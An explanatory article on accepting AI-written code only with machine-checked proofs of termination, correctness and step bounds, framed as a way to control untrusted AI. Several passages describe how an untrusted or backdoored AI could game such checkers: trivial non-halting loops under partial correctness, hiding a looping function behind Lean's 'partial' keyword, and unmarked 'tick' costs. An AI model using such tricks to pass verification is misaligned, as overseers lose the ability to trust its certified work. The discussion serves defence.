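# Certifying AI-written programs by accepting only code proved to halt, to meet its specification and to run in bounded time

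## What does it mean to accept only programs that come with a checked proof?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what its designers want. Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. A proof covers every input at once, including the ones nobody thought to try. The method stayed rare for decades, mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. AI systems can now write proofs as well as programs, and this has drawn attention to an arrangement in which nobody has to trust the AI system at all:

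1. People write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do.
2. An AI system writes a program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker, which is a separate and much smaller program, reads all three texts and accepts or rejects.
4. The computer runs the program only if the checker has accepted it. After a rejection the AI system may try again, as often as it likes.

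Checking the proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works or what its goals are. Suppose somebody has trained the system to slip a flaw into the code. If the flaw violates the specification, no valid proof exists, but if it lies outside what the specification covers, the checker accepts the program anyway. Users therefore have to trust the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware instead of the AI system.

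*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. AI agents write all the code and proofs. A human reviews only the specifications, which the system then freezes so that the agents working to them cannot edit them. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces this division of labour to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that the programmer write definite assertions about a routine, which a checker (at that time a person) could verify one by one. The correctness of the whole routine would follow from these assertions.

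### Preconditions, postconditions and a sorted list

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input before the program starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it finishes, typically as a relation between input and output. If the input violates the precondition, the specification doesn't restrict what the program does.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved a theorem about the result. The theorem's postcondition is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original data, at every compression level. Its precondition is that the data take up less than one gibibyte. That limit came from how Claude built the proof, and a human engineer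 would probably have removed it.

Sorting a list of integers makes a simpler example. Let the input be any finite list of integers; there is no further precondition. The postcondition has two clauses:

- **In order:** each element of the output is less than or equal to the one after it.
- **Permutation:** every integer occurs in the output exactly as often as it occurs in the input.

For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the output 1, 2, 3, 3 meets both clauses. The output 1, 2, 3 is in order but is missing a 3, so it fails the second. Apt and Olderog recount that Foley and Hoare used the same two clauses for a section of an array when they proved the sorting program Quicksort correct in 1971. Foley and Hoare also required the program to leave everything outside that section unchanged.

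### Why the proof must cover halting

It seems natural to say that a program is correct if its result always meets the postcondition. But this leaves open what happens when there is no result. Computer scientists write {*P*} *S* {*Q*} for the claim that program *S*, started where precondition *P* holds, leads to postcondition *Q*, and they read the claim in two ways. Apt and Olderog define them roughly so:

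- **Partial correctness:** every run of *S* that starts in a state satisfying *P* and comes to an end, ends in a state satisfying *Q*.
- **Total correctness:** every run of *S* that starts in a state satisfying *P* comes to an end, and ends in a state satisfying *Q*.

The weaker reading, partial correctness, ignores runs that go on forever. The program "while true, do nothing" has no runs that end, so it is trivially true that every run that ends produces a sorted list. The program is therefore partially correct as a sorting program, and it is partially correct for any other specification for the same reason.

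One can watch this happen inside the proof rules. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the 1969 paper that founded this style of reasoning, gave a rule for loops. In today's notation:

from {*P* ∧ *B*} *S* {*P*} infer {*P*} while *B* do *S* {*P* ∧ ¬*B*}

Under this rule, if one pass through the loop body keeps *P* true, then when the loop ends, *P* is still true and the loop condition *B* is false. If *B* is "true" and the body does nothing, the body keeps any *P* true, so the rule applies, and its conclusion is that "true" is false after the loop. Every statement follows from this contradiction, including "the output is in order and is a permutation of the input". The proof takes a few lines and contains no mistake. If the checker demanded only partial correctness, an AI system could submit this loop for every task, and the checker would have to accept it.

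The same thing can happen by accident, as it did in Hoare's own example, a program that divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. All numbers are nonnegative integers. The program starts with remainder *r* = *x* and quotient *q* = 0, and as long as *y* ≤ *r* it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that *x* = *r* + *y*·*q* and *r* < *y* when the program ends. But if *y* is 0, the program subtracts zero forever. The postcondition then requires a remainder smaller than zero, which no nonnegative integer can be, so the theorem holds in this case only because the program never halts. Apt and Olderog note that a proof of halting needs the precondition *y* > 0. Requiring total correctness therefore makes explicit an assumption that the weaker theorem left unstated.

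Hoare knew about the gap. He wrote in the 1969 paper that its rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates". He also listed failures such as numbers outside the machine's range or a shortage of storage, and suggested leaving those to the machine, which can give a warning. Total correctness, as used here, rules out endless loops and crashes caused by the program's own logic, but not failures caused by too little memory. It also sets no time limit, so a program that halts after a billion years is still total. The full demand on AI-written code therefore adds a proved upper limit on the number of steps.

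### Why the AI system has to supply the proof

The AI system has to send a proof with the program because no checker could work out, for every program, whether it is correct. This is a theorem that goes back to Turing's work of the 1930s.

Suppose a program *H* could read the text of any program and always answer correctly whether it halts. Then one could write a program *G* that runs *H* on *G*'s own text, loops forever if *H* answers "halts", and stops if *H* answers "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so *H* cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no procedure solves it in every case.

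In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to program behaviour in general. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a procedure could tell correct sorting programs from all others. For any program *A* and input *i*, we could write a new program that first runs *A* on *i*, discards the result, and then sorts its own input by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly if and only if *A* halts on *i*. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

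Because real computers have finite memory, one can in principle determine whether a program halts by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. This method is useless in practice, because even a machine with a million bits of memory has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, a number about three hundred thousand digits long.

The undecidability of termination is a much weaker reason to settle for partial correctness when the author of a program must also deliver the proof. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) gives undecidability as the motivation for partial correctness. Undecidability means that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A particular program can still have a proof that it halts, and an author who knows that a proof is due can write a program that is easy to prove things about.

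Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Hoare's proof for the division program has twelve lines, each labelled with the axiom or rule that justifies it. The second line concerns the assignment *r* := *x*, which copies the value of *x* into *r*. It states that *x* = *r* + *y*·0 holds after the assignment if *x* = *x* + *y*·0 held before. The axiom for assignments permits this if replacing *r* by *x* in the first formula yields the second. To check the line, one makes the replacement and compares the result with the second formula symbol by symbol, which requires no insight into division. Since a proof has finitely many lines, the checking always ends.

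This is also why a checker can be small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a 300-line Python verifier for the proof language MetaMath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A checker can also check proofs too long for any human to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced full confidence in the proof a day later.

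The checker rejects some correct programs, usually because the AI system failed to find a proof or because no one knows how to prove them correct. Imagine a sorting program that, unless its list is empty, first sets *n* to the length of the list. Until *n* reaches 1, the program halves it if it is even and replaces it by 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Then it sorts the list. This program sorts every list if and only if the Collatz conjecture, which says that this process always reaches 1, is true. Getting the program accepted would therefore require a proof of the conjecture.

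Any checker that accepts only programs that halt on every input must also reject some programs that always halt. This is true even for programs that take a number and return a number. Feeding the checker every possible text in turn would list all the programs it will ever accept. A new program could then take an input *n*, run the *n*th program on the list with input *n*, and add 1 to the result. The new program always halts, because every program on the list does. It also differs from the *n*th program on input *n*, so it is not on the list, and the checker rejects it, whatever proof comes with it.

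Rejecting correct programs that lack a checked proof does almost no harm for sorting, because there are many ways to sort and several have easy proofs. If an AI system's clever version is rejected, it can submit a simpler one. The harm would be greater where nobody can prove the only fast enough program correct. In either case, the mistake is to reject a good program, which is safer than accepting a bad one. Philipp likewise notes that when a checker rejects valid evidence, this reduces its coverage but never its soundness.

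### The tools

People or AI systems write programs, theorems and proofs in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, and a small kernel does the final checking. Automatic program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus turn annotated code into logical conditions and pass these to a solver.

- **Lean** is a programming language and a proof assistant in one, so that a program and the proofs about it stand in the same language. Its developers point out in a presentation by Lean (2026) that independent programmers have rewritten the kernel in other languages, and that disagreements between kernels expose bugs.
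- **Rocq**, formerly Coq, is an older proof assistant that goes back to French research of the 1980s. Its users, too, write functions and theorems about them in one language and leave the checking to a kernel.
- **Dafny** is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove, largely automatically, that the code meets the specification written beside it. In harder cases the author has to help with hints, for instance a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.
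- **Verus** does similar work for programs in Rust, an existing language for fast low-level software. It translates each function into queries for the solver Z3 and accepts the function if Z3 answers every query with "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists.

The phrase "small trusted checker" describes the first pair better than the second. As Philipp stresses, Verus's verdict depends on the solver and the translation, and both are large programs with bugs.

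### The case for using this on AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed this arrangement in 2023 as a way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and finding the proof. People write the specification, with AI assistance. AI may do the other three tasks, "but not the proof-checker". Tegmark and Omohundro reason that no degree of intelligence enables a system to prove a falsehood, so a valid proof is equally trustworthy whether its author is friendly or hostile. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares the proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise once found.

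A checked proof seems enough to show that a program meets its specification, provided the checker is sound. Tegmark and Omohundro go further. They want hardware that runs only proof-carrying code (software that travels with its own proof), and they call this the only guaranteed way of controlling superhuman AI. This would require a formal specification of harm. They mention "don't drive humanity extinct" as a requirement, then set it aside in favour of better-specified problems, such as keeping intruders without valid credentials out of a computer. The argument is strongest for tasks like sorting, where two lines are enough to specify everything we want from the result.

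In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues for proved code without assuming superintelligence. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Companies rationally did without proofs because, for most software, bugs cost less than that and users bear much of the cost anyway. That calculation changes if AI writes the proofs. Language models are unusually well suited to the task, because the checker rejects a made-up proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann would then prefer proved AI code to code written by hand.

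Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the difficult part, which still takes expertise but far less labour than a proof. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that by the autumn of 2026 several startups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, were working on AI that verifies ordinary software in Lean. Metz adds that this is harder than mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first write down how each application should behave.

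## How does a checker establish that a program halts on every input?

A proof that a program halts nearly always shows that something gets smaller each time the program repeats itself, and that it can't keep getting smaller forever. Programs repeat themselves through loops or through recursion, where a function calls itself on new arguments. The checker only has to confirm that something shrinks in each loop and each recursive call, which is much easier than predicting what the program will do.

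### Recursion on parts of the input

The most restrictive method lets a function call itself only on a piece of its own input. Insertion sort needs nothing more. A list of integers is either empty, [], or it consists of a first element x and a remaining list xs, for which programmers write x :: xs. One function inserts a number into a list that is already in order, and a second function uses it to sort:

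```
insert(x, [])      = [x]
insert(x, y :: ys) = x :: y :: ys          if x ≤ y
                   = y :: insert(x, ys)    otherwise

sort([])           = []
sort(x :: xs)      = insert(x, sort(xs))
```

The checker must examine two recursive calls. The function `insert` calls itself on ys, which is a part of its input y :: ys. The other argument, x, stays the same, but one shrinking argument is enough. The function `sort` calls itself on xs, which is a part of x :: xs, and also calls `insert`, which the checker has already shown to halt. Since every list is finite, both functions must stop calling themselves by the time they reach the empty list. The checker also confirms that the equations cover both forms of list, because a program with a missing case could crash.

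One way a checker can establish that a program halts is to require structural recursion. It compares the argument in each recursive call with the pattern on the left of the equation, which takes no arithmetic. In *Total Functional Programming*, David Turner (2004), who designed the programming language Miranda, proposed a way of programming that excludes endless computation from the start. According to a blog summary of the paper, also called *Total functional programming*, Turner's rule is that a function may call itself only on syntactic parts of its parameter. Turner held that many common algorithms fit the rule, though some need a change of style or an extra data structure.

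### Termination measures

Quicksort fails the structural check. It takes the first element *p*, collects the remaining elements smaller than *p* in one list and the others in a second list, sorts both lists by calling itself, and joins the results with *p* in between. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the list of smaller elements is 1, 2, which can't be produced by removing elements from the front of the input.

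The length does shrink. Both new lists consist of elements of the input other than *p*, so each is at least one element shorter. Length is a termination measure for quicksort, a quantity computed from the arguments that falls at every recursive call. The author names the measure and supplies a proof that it falls, and the checker checks the proof.

The values of the measure must come from a well-founded order, which is one with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers qualify, since from 15 one can step down at most 15 times. The integers don't qualify, because the sequence 0, −1, −2, ... descends forever. The positive fractions don't either, because one can keep halving them.

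Loops work the same way. In Hoare's division program, the remainder *r* is the measure. It falls by *y* on each pass, so the proof needs the precondition *y* > 0.

Some measures take ingenuity. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give a function of two integers *x* and *y*. If *x* is negative it stops, and otherwise it calls itself with *x* + *y* in place of *x* and *y* − 1 in place of *y*. While *y* is positive, *x* grows, so *x* can't be the measure, and *y* falls but has no lower limit. The measure that works is

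m(*x*, *y*) = (*y* + 1)² + 2*x*.

After the call, the measure is *y*² + 2*x* + 2*y*, which is 1 less than before. Whenever the function calls itself, *x* is at least 0, so the measure is also at least 0. Starting from *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, the arguments are (2, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1), (2, −2), (0, −3) and (−3, −4), and the measure takes the values 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

In another of their examples, both arguments only grow. The function takes natural numbers *a* and *b*, and while 0 < *a* < *b* it triples *a* and doubles *b*. Each step reduces the ratio *b*/*a* by a third. The ratio may not be a whole number, so it can't be used directly, but 3*b*/*a* rounded down can. Before rounding, each step takes this value from 3*b*/*a* to 2*b*/*a*. That is a drop of *b*/*a*, which is more than 1, so the rounded value also drops.

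### Lexicographic pairs and the Ackermann function

The Ackermann function, a standard example from the 1920s, takes two natural numbers:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

The pair (*m*, *n*) is a measure under the lexicographic order, in which one pair is smaller than another if its first number is smaller, or if the first numbers are equal and its second number is smaller. Neither *n* nor *m* + *n* is a measure, because the second argument can rise enormously from one call to the next. The lexicographic order is well-founded because in a descending sequence the first number never rises and can fall only finitely often. Once it has stopped falling, the second number has to fall at every step, which it can also do only finitely often.

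The definition contains three recursive calls:

- A(*m*, 1), in the second equation: the first number falls from *m* + 1 to *m*.
- A(*m* + 1, *n*), the inner call in the third equation: the first number stays the same and the second falls from *n* + 1 to *n*.
- A(*m*, …), the outer call in the third equation: the first number falls from *m* + 1 to *m*.

The second argument of the outer call is the result of the inner call, about which nothing is known yet. That doesn't matter, because the first number decreases, and that alone decides the comparison.

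In principle, the measure could be a single natural number, but it would have to be at least as large as the longest chain of calls still to come. For A(4, 2), that number has more than 19,000 digits. The checker still accepts the function, though no computer could finish running it on these inputs.

### Why an endless definition ruins a proof assistant

A program defined by f(*x*) = 1 + f(*x*) calls itself until the memory runs out. But a proof assistant also treats definitions as equations that proofs can use. Subtracting f(0) from both sides of f(0) = 1 + f(0) gives 0 = 1, from which every statement follows. Turner uses this example to show what goes wrong when functions need not halt. The subtraction relies on the law that *e* − *e* = 0, which holds for every number *e*, but an expression that never finishes doesn't stand for a number.

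In Lean and Rocq the danger is more direct, because a proof is itself a program. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) explains that a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The false statement is a type with no values. Suppose a function is declared to return a value of this empty type, but all it does is call itself. It never returns, so it never produces such a value, but if the checker accepted it, it would count as a proof of falsehood. The same trick would prove every theorem, just as the "while true" loop met every specification under partial correctness.

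A program can also loop forever without any function that mentions itself, so Turner's rules forbid certain data types. *Total functional programming* gives the example of a type Silly, whose values are wrapped functions that each take a Silly as input. A function can unwrap such a value and apply the function inside to the value itself. If this function is given its own wrapped form as input, it runs forever. Lean and Rocq reject such types.

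Termination proofs also help with the rest of the certificate. Medley and Manolios point out that every terminating function has its own induction scheme. To prove that insertion sort returns an ordered list, one proves it for the empty list, and then for x :: xs, assuming that sort(xs) is in order. The second case then only requires showing that `insert` keeps an ordered list in order. The assumption about sort(xs) is valid because the recursion terminates.

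### The keywords that set the requirement and lift it

All three tools first try to prove termination without the author's help. Lean and Rocq look for an argument on which the recursion is structural. If Lean finds none, it guesses a measure. Dafny guesses one from the start. Both guess the pair (*m*, *n*) for the Ackermann function. In harder cases the author has to supply the measure.

| Tool | Giving the measure | Lifting the requirement |
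|---|---|---|
| Lean | `termination_by` names it, `decreasing_by` proves that it falls | `partial`, `unsafe`, `partial_fixpoint` |
| Rocq | `measure`, in a `Program Fixpoint` or `Function` definition | `Unset Guard Checking`, `bypass_check(guard)` |
| Dafny | `decreases`, after which the solver looks for the proof | `decreases *` |

Lean's `partial` keyword keeps the logic sound, but it allows a program that never halts to pass verification. A function marked `partial` runs as written, while proofs treat it as an unknown function of the right type, about which nothing further can be proved. Suppose an AI system marks a function `guess` as `partial`, makes it loop forever, and submits a sorting program that calls it. The program computes `guess(xs)`, returns the result if it is a sorted permutation of `xs`, and otherwise returns the insertion sort of `xs`. Either branch returns a sorted permutation,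 so Lean accepts a proof of the full specification, even though the program never returns anything. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem doesn't report `partial`, so whoever accepts the code has to search the program, and everything it calls, for the keyword.

A checker also needs to look for the other two Lean keywords, `unsafe` and `partial_fixpoint`. Theorems can't refer to `unsafe` functions. The keyword `partial_fixpoint` accepts some equations that are consistent even if the program never halts, such as f(*n*) = f(*n* + 1), but it rejects f(*x*) = 1 + f(*x*).

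With Rocq's switches, the function keeps its defining equation, so an author can derive 0 = 1 from it and then prove anything, but Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists any unchecked functions that a theorem depends on. Dafny permits `decreases *` only on loops and on methods, which are its executable procedures, and any method that calls a marked method must also be marked. A reader can therefore tell from the outermost method whether Dafny has proved that the whole program halts. For ordinary tasks, the simplest policy is to reject every submission that contains one of these keywords or a general bypass such as Lean's `sorry`, which leaves a proof unfinished.

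### What total languages leave out

A total language, one that admits only halting programs, always leaves out some programs that halt. One example is the language's own interpreter, which takes the text of a program in the language and an input, and returns what that program would return. The interpreter always halts because every program in the language does, but nobody can write it in that language.

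The earlier argument with a numbered list of programs applies again. Let run(*p*, *n*) be the result of the *p*th program on input *n*. If `run` belonged to the language, so would the program

d(*n*) = run(*n*, *n*) + 1.

This program would have some number *k*, so d(*k*) would equal d(*k*) + 1. The argument depends on a program being able to take its own text as ordinary input. According to Esolang's *Category:Total*, a wiki page on total languages, designers can avoid the barrier in some cases.

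The loss of expressiveness is smaller than it sounds. Turner cites Kurt Gödel's 1958 result that a very simple total language can express every function on the natural numbers that ordinary first-order arithmetic proves to be total. The language has natural numbers, functions that can take and return other functions, and structural recursion on numbers. It can express the Ackermann function of *m* and *n*, for example, by recursing on *m* to build a function that itself recurses on *n*. Lean and Rocq can express considerably more. However, Gödel's result doesn't address how fast the programs that compute these functions run.

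The Collatz function, the halve-or-triple process that held up a sorting program earlier, is a different kind of case because nobody knows whether it always halts. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Computers have confirmed that it halts for every starting value up to 2<sup>71</sup>. The number of remaining steps would work as a measure, but it is a natural number only if the sequence reaches 1, which is what we need to prove. ProofAtlas, a site on which AI agents develop mathematics, presents a Lean-checked theorem of September 2026 that a positive fraction of all starting values reach 1 within 10.46 ln *n* steps, but a termination proof has to cover every starting value.

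Deciding whether a program halts can be hard even when the program is very small. *Loop Termination and Generalized Collatz Sequences* (2026) studies loops over integer variables in which linear constraints describe each pass. For loops with a single variable, a procedure that decided whether they halt would settle cases of an open conjecture about Collatz-like sequences. If the conjecture is true, a fast procedure exists.

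### Fuel

A programmer can get around these limits by giving the program an extra argument, usually called fuel, that decreases by 1 at each recursive call. When the fuel reaches 0, the program returns "out of fuel" instead of a result. The recursion is now structural in the fuel, so even the Collatz function passes the check.

A fuelled interpreter, which stops after a limited number of steps, always halts and avoids the contradiction. Suppose d calls this interpreter with any finite amount of fuel, adds 1 to the result if there is one, and returns 0 otherwise. When d is given its own number *k*, the interpreter runs out of fuel and d returns 0. This shows only that d takes more steps on *k* than the fuel allowed.

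Fuel complicates the specification. If the specification requires only that any result the program returns be correct, and "out of fuel" is allowed, then a program that always answers "out of fuel" meets it. To rule this out, the author must also prove that the fuel suffices. This is easy for quicksort because each recursive call is on a shorter list, so fuel equal to the length of the input is enough. Nobody knows how to prove this for the Collatz program, so a user who accepts it has to accept "out of fuel" as a possible answer.

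In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* (2015), McBride has a program in a total language describe the recursive calls it would make, without fixing how to carry them out. One can then run the description for a limited number of calls, or prove that the calls come to an end for particular inputs. McBride concludes that total languages don't have to give up general recursion, as long as they don't treat a description of a computation as a guarantee that it finishes.

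### Programs that should run forever

A web server or an operating system is not supposed to halt, so it has no final result for a postcondition to describe. To handle such programs, Turner distinguishes data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite, such as an endless stream of responses. In *Ensuring Termination in ESFP* (2000), Telford and Turner require recursion over data to be well-founded. They also require corecursion, which defines codata, to be productive, meaning that each further piece of the output arrives after a finite amount of work. The compiler has to enforce both rules automatically.

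The definition count(*n*) = *n* :: count(*n* + 1) never finishes, but it is productive, because each number appears before the next call begins. A program that goes through 0, 2, 4 and so on and outputs only odd numbers is not productive, because it searches forever for its first piece of output. Rocq applies a simple test that resembles structural recursion. The function may call itself only directly behind a piece of output.

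For a server, the proof covers one function, `step(state, request)`, which returns a response and a new state. The author proves that `step` halts on every state and request, that the response is right for that request, and that the new state is also valid. Every request therefore gets a correct answer, however long the server runs. The author can write `step` as a total function and call it from a short endless loop, marked `partial` in Lean or `decreases *` in Dafny. Reviewers allow the marker only there and read the few lines around it themselves.

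Productivity can be hard to prove when a program's output feeds back into its computation. *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* (Gibbons, 2025) discusses a program by Richard Bird that generates the prime numbers from a list defined partly in terms of itself. Bird's textbook leaves the correctness proof, including the proof of productivity, as an exercise, and Gibbons shows that the book's hint is wrong. Machine-checking the proof would have exposed such an error at once.

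### Language models that look for measures

Language models are good at predicting whether a program halts. Medley and Manolios cite a study in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked just behind the best tool in the termination category of a 2025 verification competition. But a checker needs a proof it can verify, and a prediction doesn't include one. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten small Python functions into a language with a verifier. The model first wrote factorial recursively and failed to prove that it terminates. It then switched to a simple loop, and the proof succeeded.

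Medley and Manolios prevented such a change of program by giving the model a finished function and asking only for a measure. They used two open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B. Each fits on a single graphics processor, so the best models of late 2026 would presumably do better. The measures were checked by ACL2s, a version of the proof assistant ACL2, which requires a termination proof before it admits a function. ACL2s first checks that the proposed measure is well formed and then tries to prove that it falls at each recursive call. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for a counterexample, meaning arguments for which the measure doesn't fall. The model receives the counterexample, or the prover's diagnosis if ACL2s finds none, and tries again.

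The test set began with 42 terminating functions from a university course and past termination competitions. With this feedback, gpt-oss-120b solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems, while the analysis built into ACL2s solved 65% and 63%. The function that triples *a* and doubles *b* was near the limit of the model's ability, and it found the rounded ratio in two of twenty attempts. The built-in analysis can't solve that problem.

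Because the models might have seen these problems in training, Medley and Manolios combined them into hundreds of new ones. The simplest method, stacking, joins two functions into one with an extra true-or-false argument that selects which to run. They ran nine ablations on the stacked problems, varying whether the model saw nothing, its last attempt, errors in the form of the measure, or failed proofs as well, with or without a history of earlier rounds. With thirty minutes per problem, both models did best when they saw failed proofs and no history. For gpt-oss-120b, no feedback was among the four best settings, so repeated guessing already works well. On hard problems the model sometimes got stuck, adding 3,121 to a failed measure, then 3,122, then 3,123, until it had used up its context window.

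Combining the model with ACL2s's built-in analysis worked better than using either alone. ACL2s breaks a function into its separate loops and picks one it can't prove terminates. The model looks for a measure for that loop alone, and ACL2s takes the measure as a hint and resumes its analysis. The combination solved 39% more of the stacked problems than the model alone, and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis.

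The gain comes from the model's surprising difficulty with stacked functions. The sum of two functions' measures is a measure for the stacked function, because each call lowers one and leaves the other unchanged. A model that split the problem this way should succeed about as often as it solves both parts separately. On seven of ten hard problems, gpt-oss-120b did no better than that and often did worse, even when the prompt explained how the function was built and how to construct the measure.

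## If a program is proved to halt, how long may it take?

A proof that a program halts sets no useful limit on its running time. Suppose a sorting program first counts down from 2<sup>64</sup> to 0 and then runs insertion sort. The counter is a termination measure for the countdown, so the checker accepts the program as totally correct, even though the countdown takes about 585 years at a billion steps per second. The termination proof contains the number of passes, since the counter starts at 2<sup>64</sup> and falls by 1 each time, but proving termination doesn't require that number to be small.

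### How much verified programs differ in speed

Large differences also arise without any bad intent. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, had two AI systems write verified programs from the same three specifications, which fix the output for every input but leave the speed open. The programs were a Sudoku solver, a compressor that must find the shortest encoding, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each wrote a first version with its proofs and then spent one round making it faster. The verifier Dafny accepted all twelve programs. Their running times in seconds were:

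| Program | Workload | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT, first version | GPT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | hard puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Sudoku | 3,000 puzzles | 0.40 | 0.31 | over 900 | 4.31 |
| Compressor | 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crash | 25.63 |
| Compressor | 2 MB of DNA | 0.33 | 0.24 | crash | 28.55 |
| Compressor | 1 MB, periodic | 0.32 | 0.12 | crash | 3.26 |
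| Interpreter | a billion steps | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |
| Interpreter | Ackermann function | 27.7 | 6.5 | 787.6 | 714.5 |
| Interpreter | prime sieve | 23.6 | 6.6 | over 900 | 61.7 |

On the hard puzzles, the slowest accepted solver took at least 6,900 times as long as the fastest. Even after optimisation, GPT 6 Astra's programs took between 9 and 368 times as long as Claude's. The crashes were stack overflows, meaning the program ran out of the memory that holds unfinished function calls. They don't contradict the termination proofs, which assume enough memory.

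GPT 6 Astra finished everything in 33 minutes for an estimated $47, while Claude took 21 hours and cost $1,026. Henniger and colleagues leave open whether GPT 6 Astra would have matched Claude given the same amount of time. They plan to let specifications include limits on running time, because the AI system currently makes every decision about speed.

### Making the step count part of the specification

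A proof that bounds a program's running time needs a definition of a step. The usual way to provide one is to extend the language's semantics, the mathematical definition of how its programs run, by assigning each basic operation a number of steps. The length of a run is then the sum over its operations. Silva, Barbosa and Florido (2022), in *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds*, write {*P*} *S* {*Q* | *t*} for the claim that program *S*, started in a state where *P* holds, halts after at most *t* steps in a state where *Q* holds.

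Proof rules for such claims go back to Hanne Riis Nielson's thesis of 1984. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, uses these three, among others:

- Two statements in sequence cost at most the sum of their bounds.
- A conditional costs at most its test plus the more expensive of its branches.
- A loop that makes at most *K* passes costs at most *K* times its test and body, plus one last test, which fails.

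A proved bound on the number of steps a program takes also makes a separate termination proof unnecessary. As long as every loop test and every call counts as at least one step, a program that ran forever would eventually exceed any bound.

Insertion sort is short enough to work through. The version below counts comparisons between list elements and returns the count along with the list, as *A Relational Logic for Higher-Order Programs* (2017) also does:

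```
insert(x, [])      = ([x], 0)
insert(x, y :: ys) = (x :: y :: ys, 1)    if x ≤ y
                   = (y :: zs, c + 1)     otherwise,

where (zs, c) = insert(x, ys)

sort([])           = ([], 0)
sort(x :: xs)      = (zs, c + d)          where (ys, c) = sort(xs)

and (zs, d) = insert(x, ys)
```

The specification gets a third clause next to "in order" and "permutation": for a list of length *n*, the count is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The proof follows the recursion. Inserting into a list of length *k* takes at most *k* comparisons. This holds for the empty list, which takes none. For a longer list, the function makes one comparison and then either stops or inserts into a list of length *k* − 1. When `sort` handles a list of length *n*, it sorts the last *n* − 1 elements and inserts the first element into the result, which takes at most *n* − 1 comparisons. The total is therefore at most

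0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The last step relies on the sorted list having the same length as the unsorted one, which follows from the permutation clause. Proofs of time bounds often depend on correctness in this way, so it is convenient to prove both together.

For *n* = 1,000 the limit is 499,500 comparisons. A list in strictly descending order reaches it, because each element must move past all those already sorted. A list already in order needs only 999.

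The limit in the specification determines which algorithms qualify. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a computer science library for Lean, includes a theorem that merge sort makes at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 elements that is 10,000. If a customer puts this limit in the specification, insertion sort no longer passes. *Decalf* (2023) states a bound differently, by proving that insertion sort is "less than or equal to" a simpler program, which adds *n*² to the comparison count and then returns the sorted list. This single inequality covers both the result and the number of comparisons, though *n*² is about twice the limit derived above.

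The limit should be an explicit formula, not just an order of magnitude. Computer scientists often say that a program takes "on the order of *n*² steps", meaning at most *c*·*n*² for some constant *c* and all large enough *n*. The 585-year countdown adds a constant number of steps, so the sorting program that begins with it still fits this description.

It also matters who chooses which operations to count. In CSLib's approach, the programmer uses a command called `tick` to mark the operations that count towards the running time. Its merge sort marks only comparisons, so splitting the list and measuring its length are not counted. Barrett and colleagues warn that a user could place the marks wrongly by accident. An untrusted AI system could do it on purpose, by leaving the countdown unmarked. The counts therefore have to come from the semantics or from an automatic transformation of the program.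 *Automating Sized Type Inference for Complexity Analysis (Technical Report)* (2017) describes such a transformation, which passes a clock through every function so that a bound on the clock's size gives a bound on the running time.

Researchers have also begun using language models to prove running times. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), models propose evolutionary algorithms, which search by repeated random variation and selection, and prove bounds on their running time in Lean. Systems such as AlphaEvolve also use a language model to invent algorithms, but judge them only by running them on benchmarks.

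### Types that pay for the steps in advance

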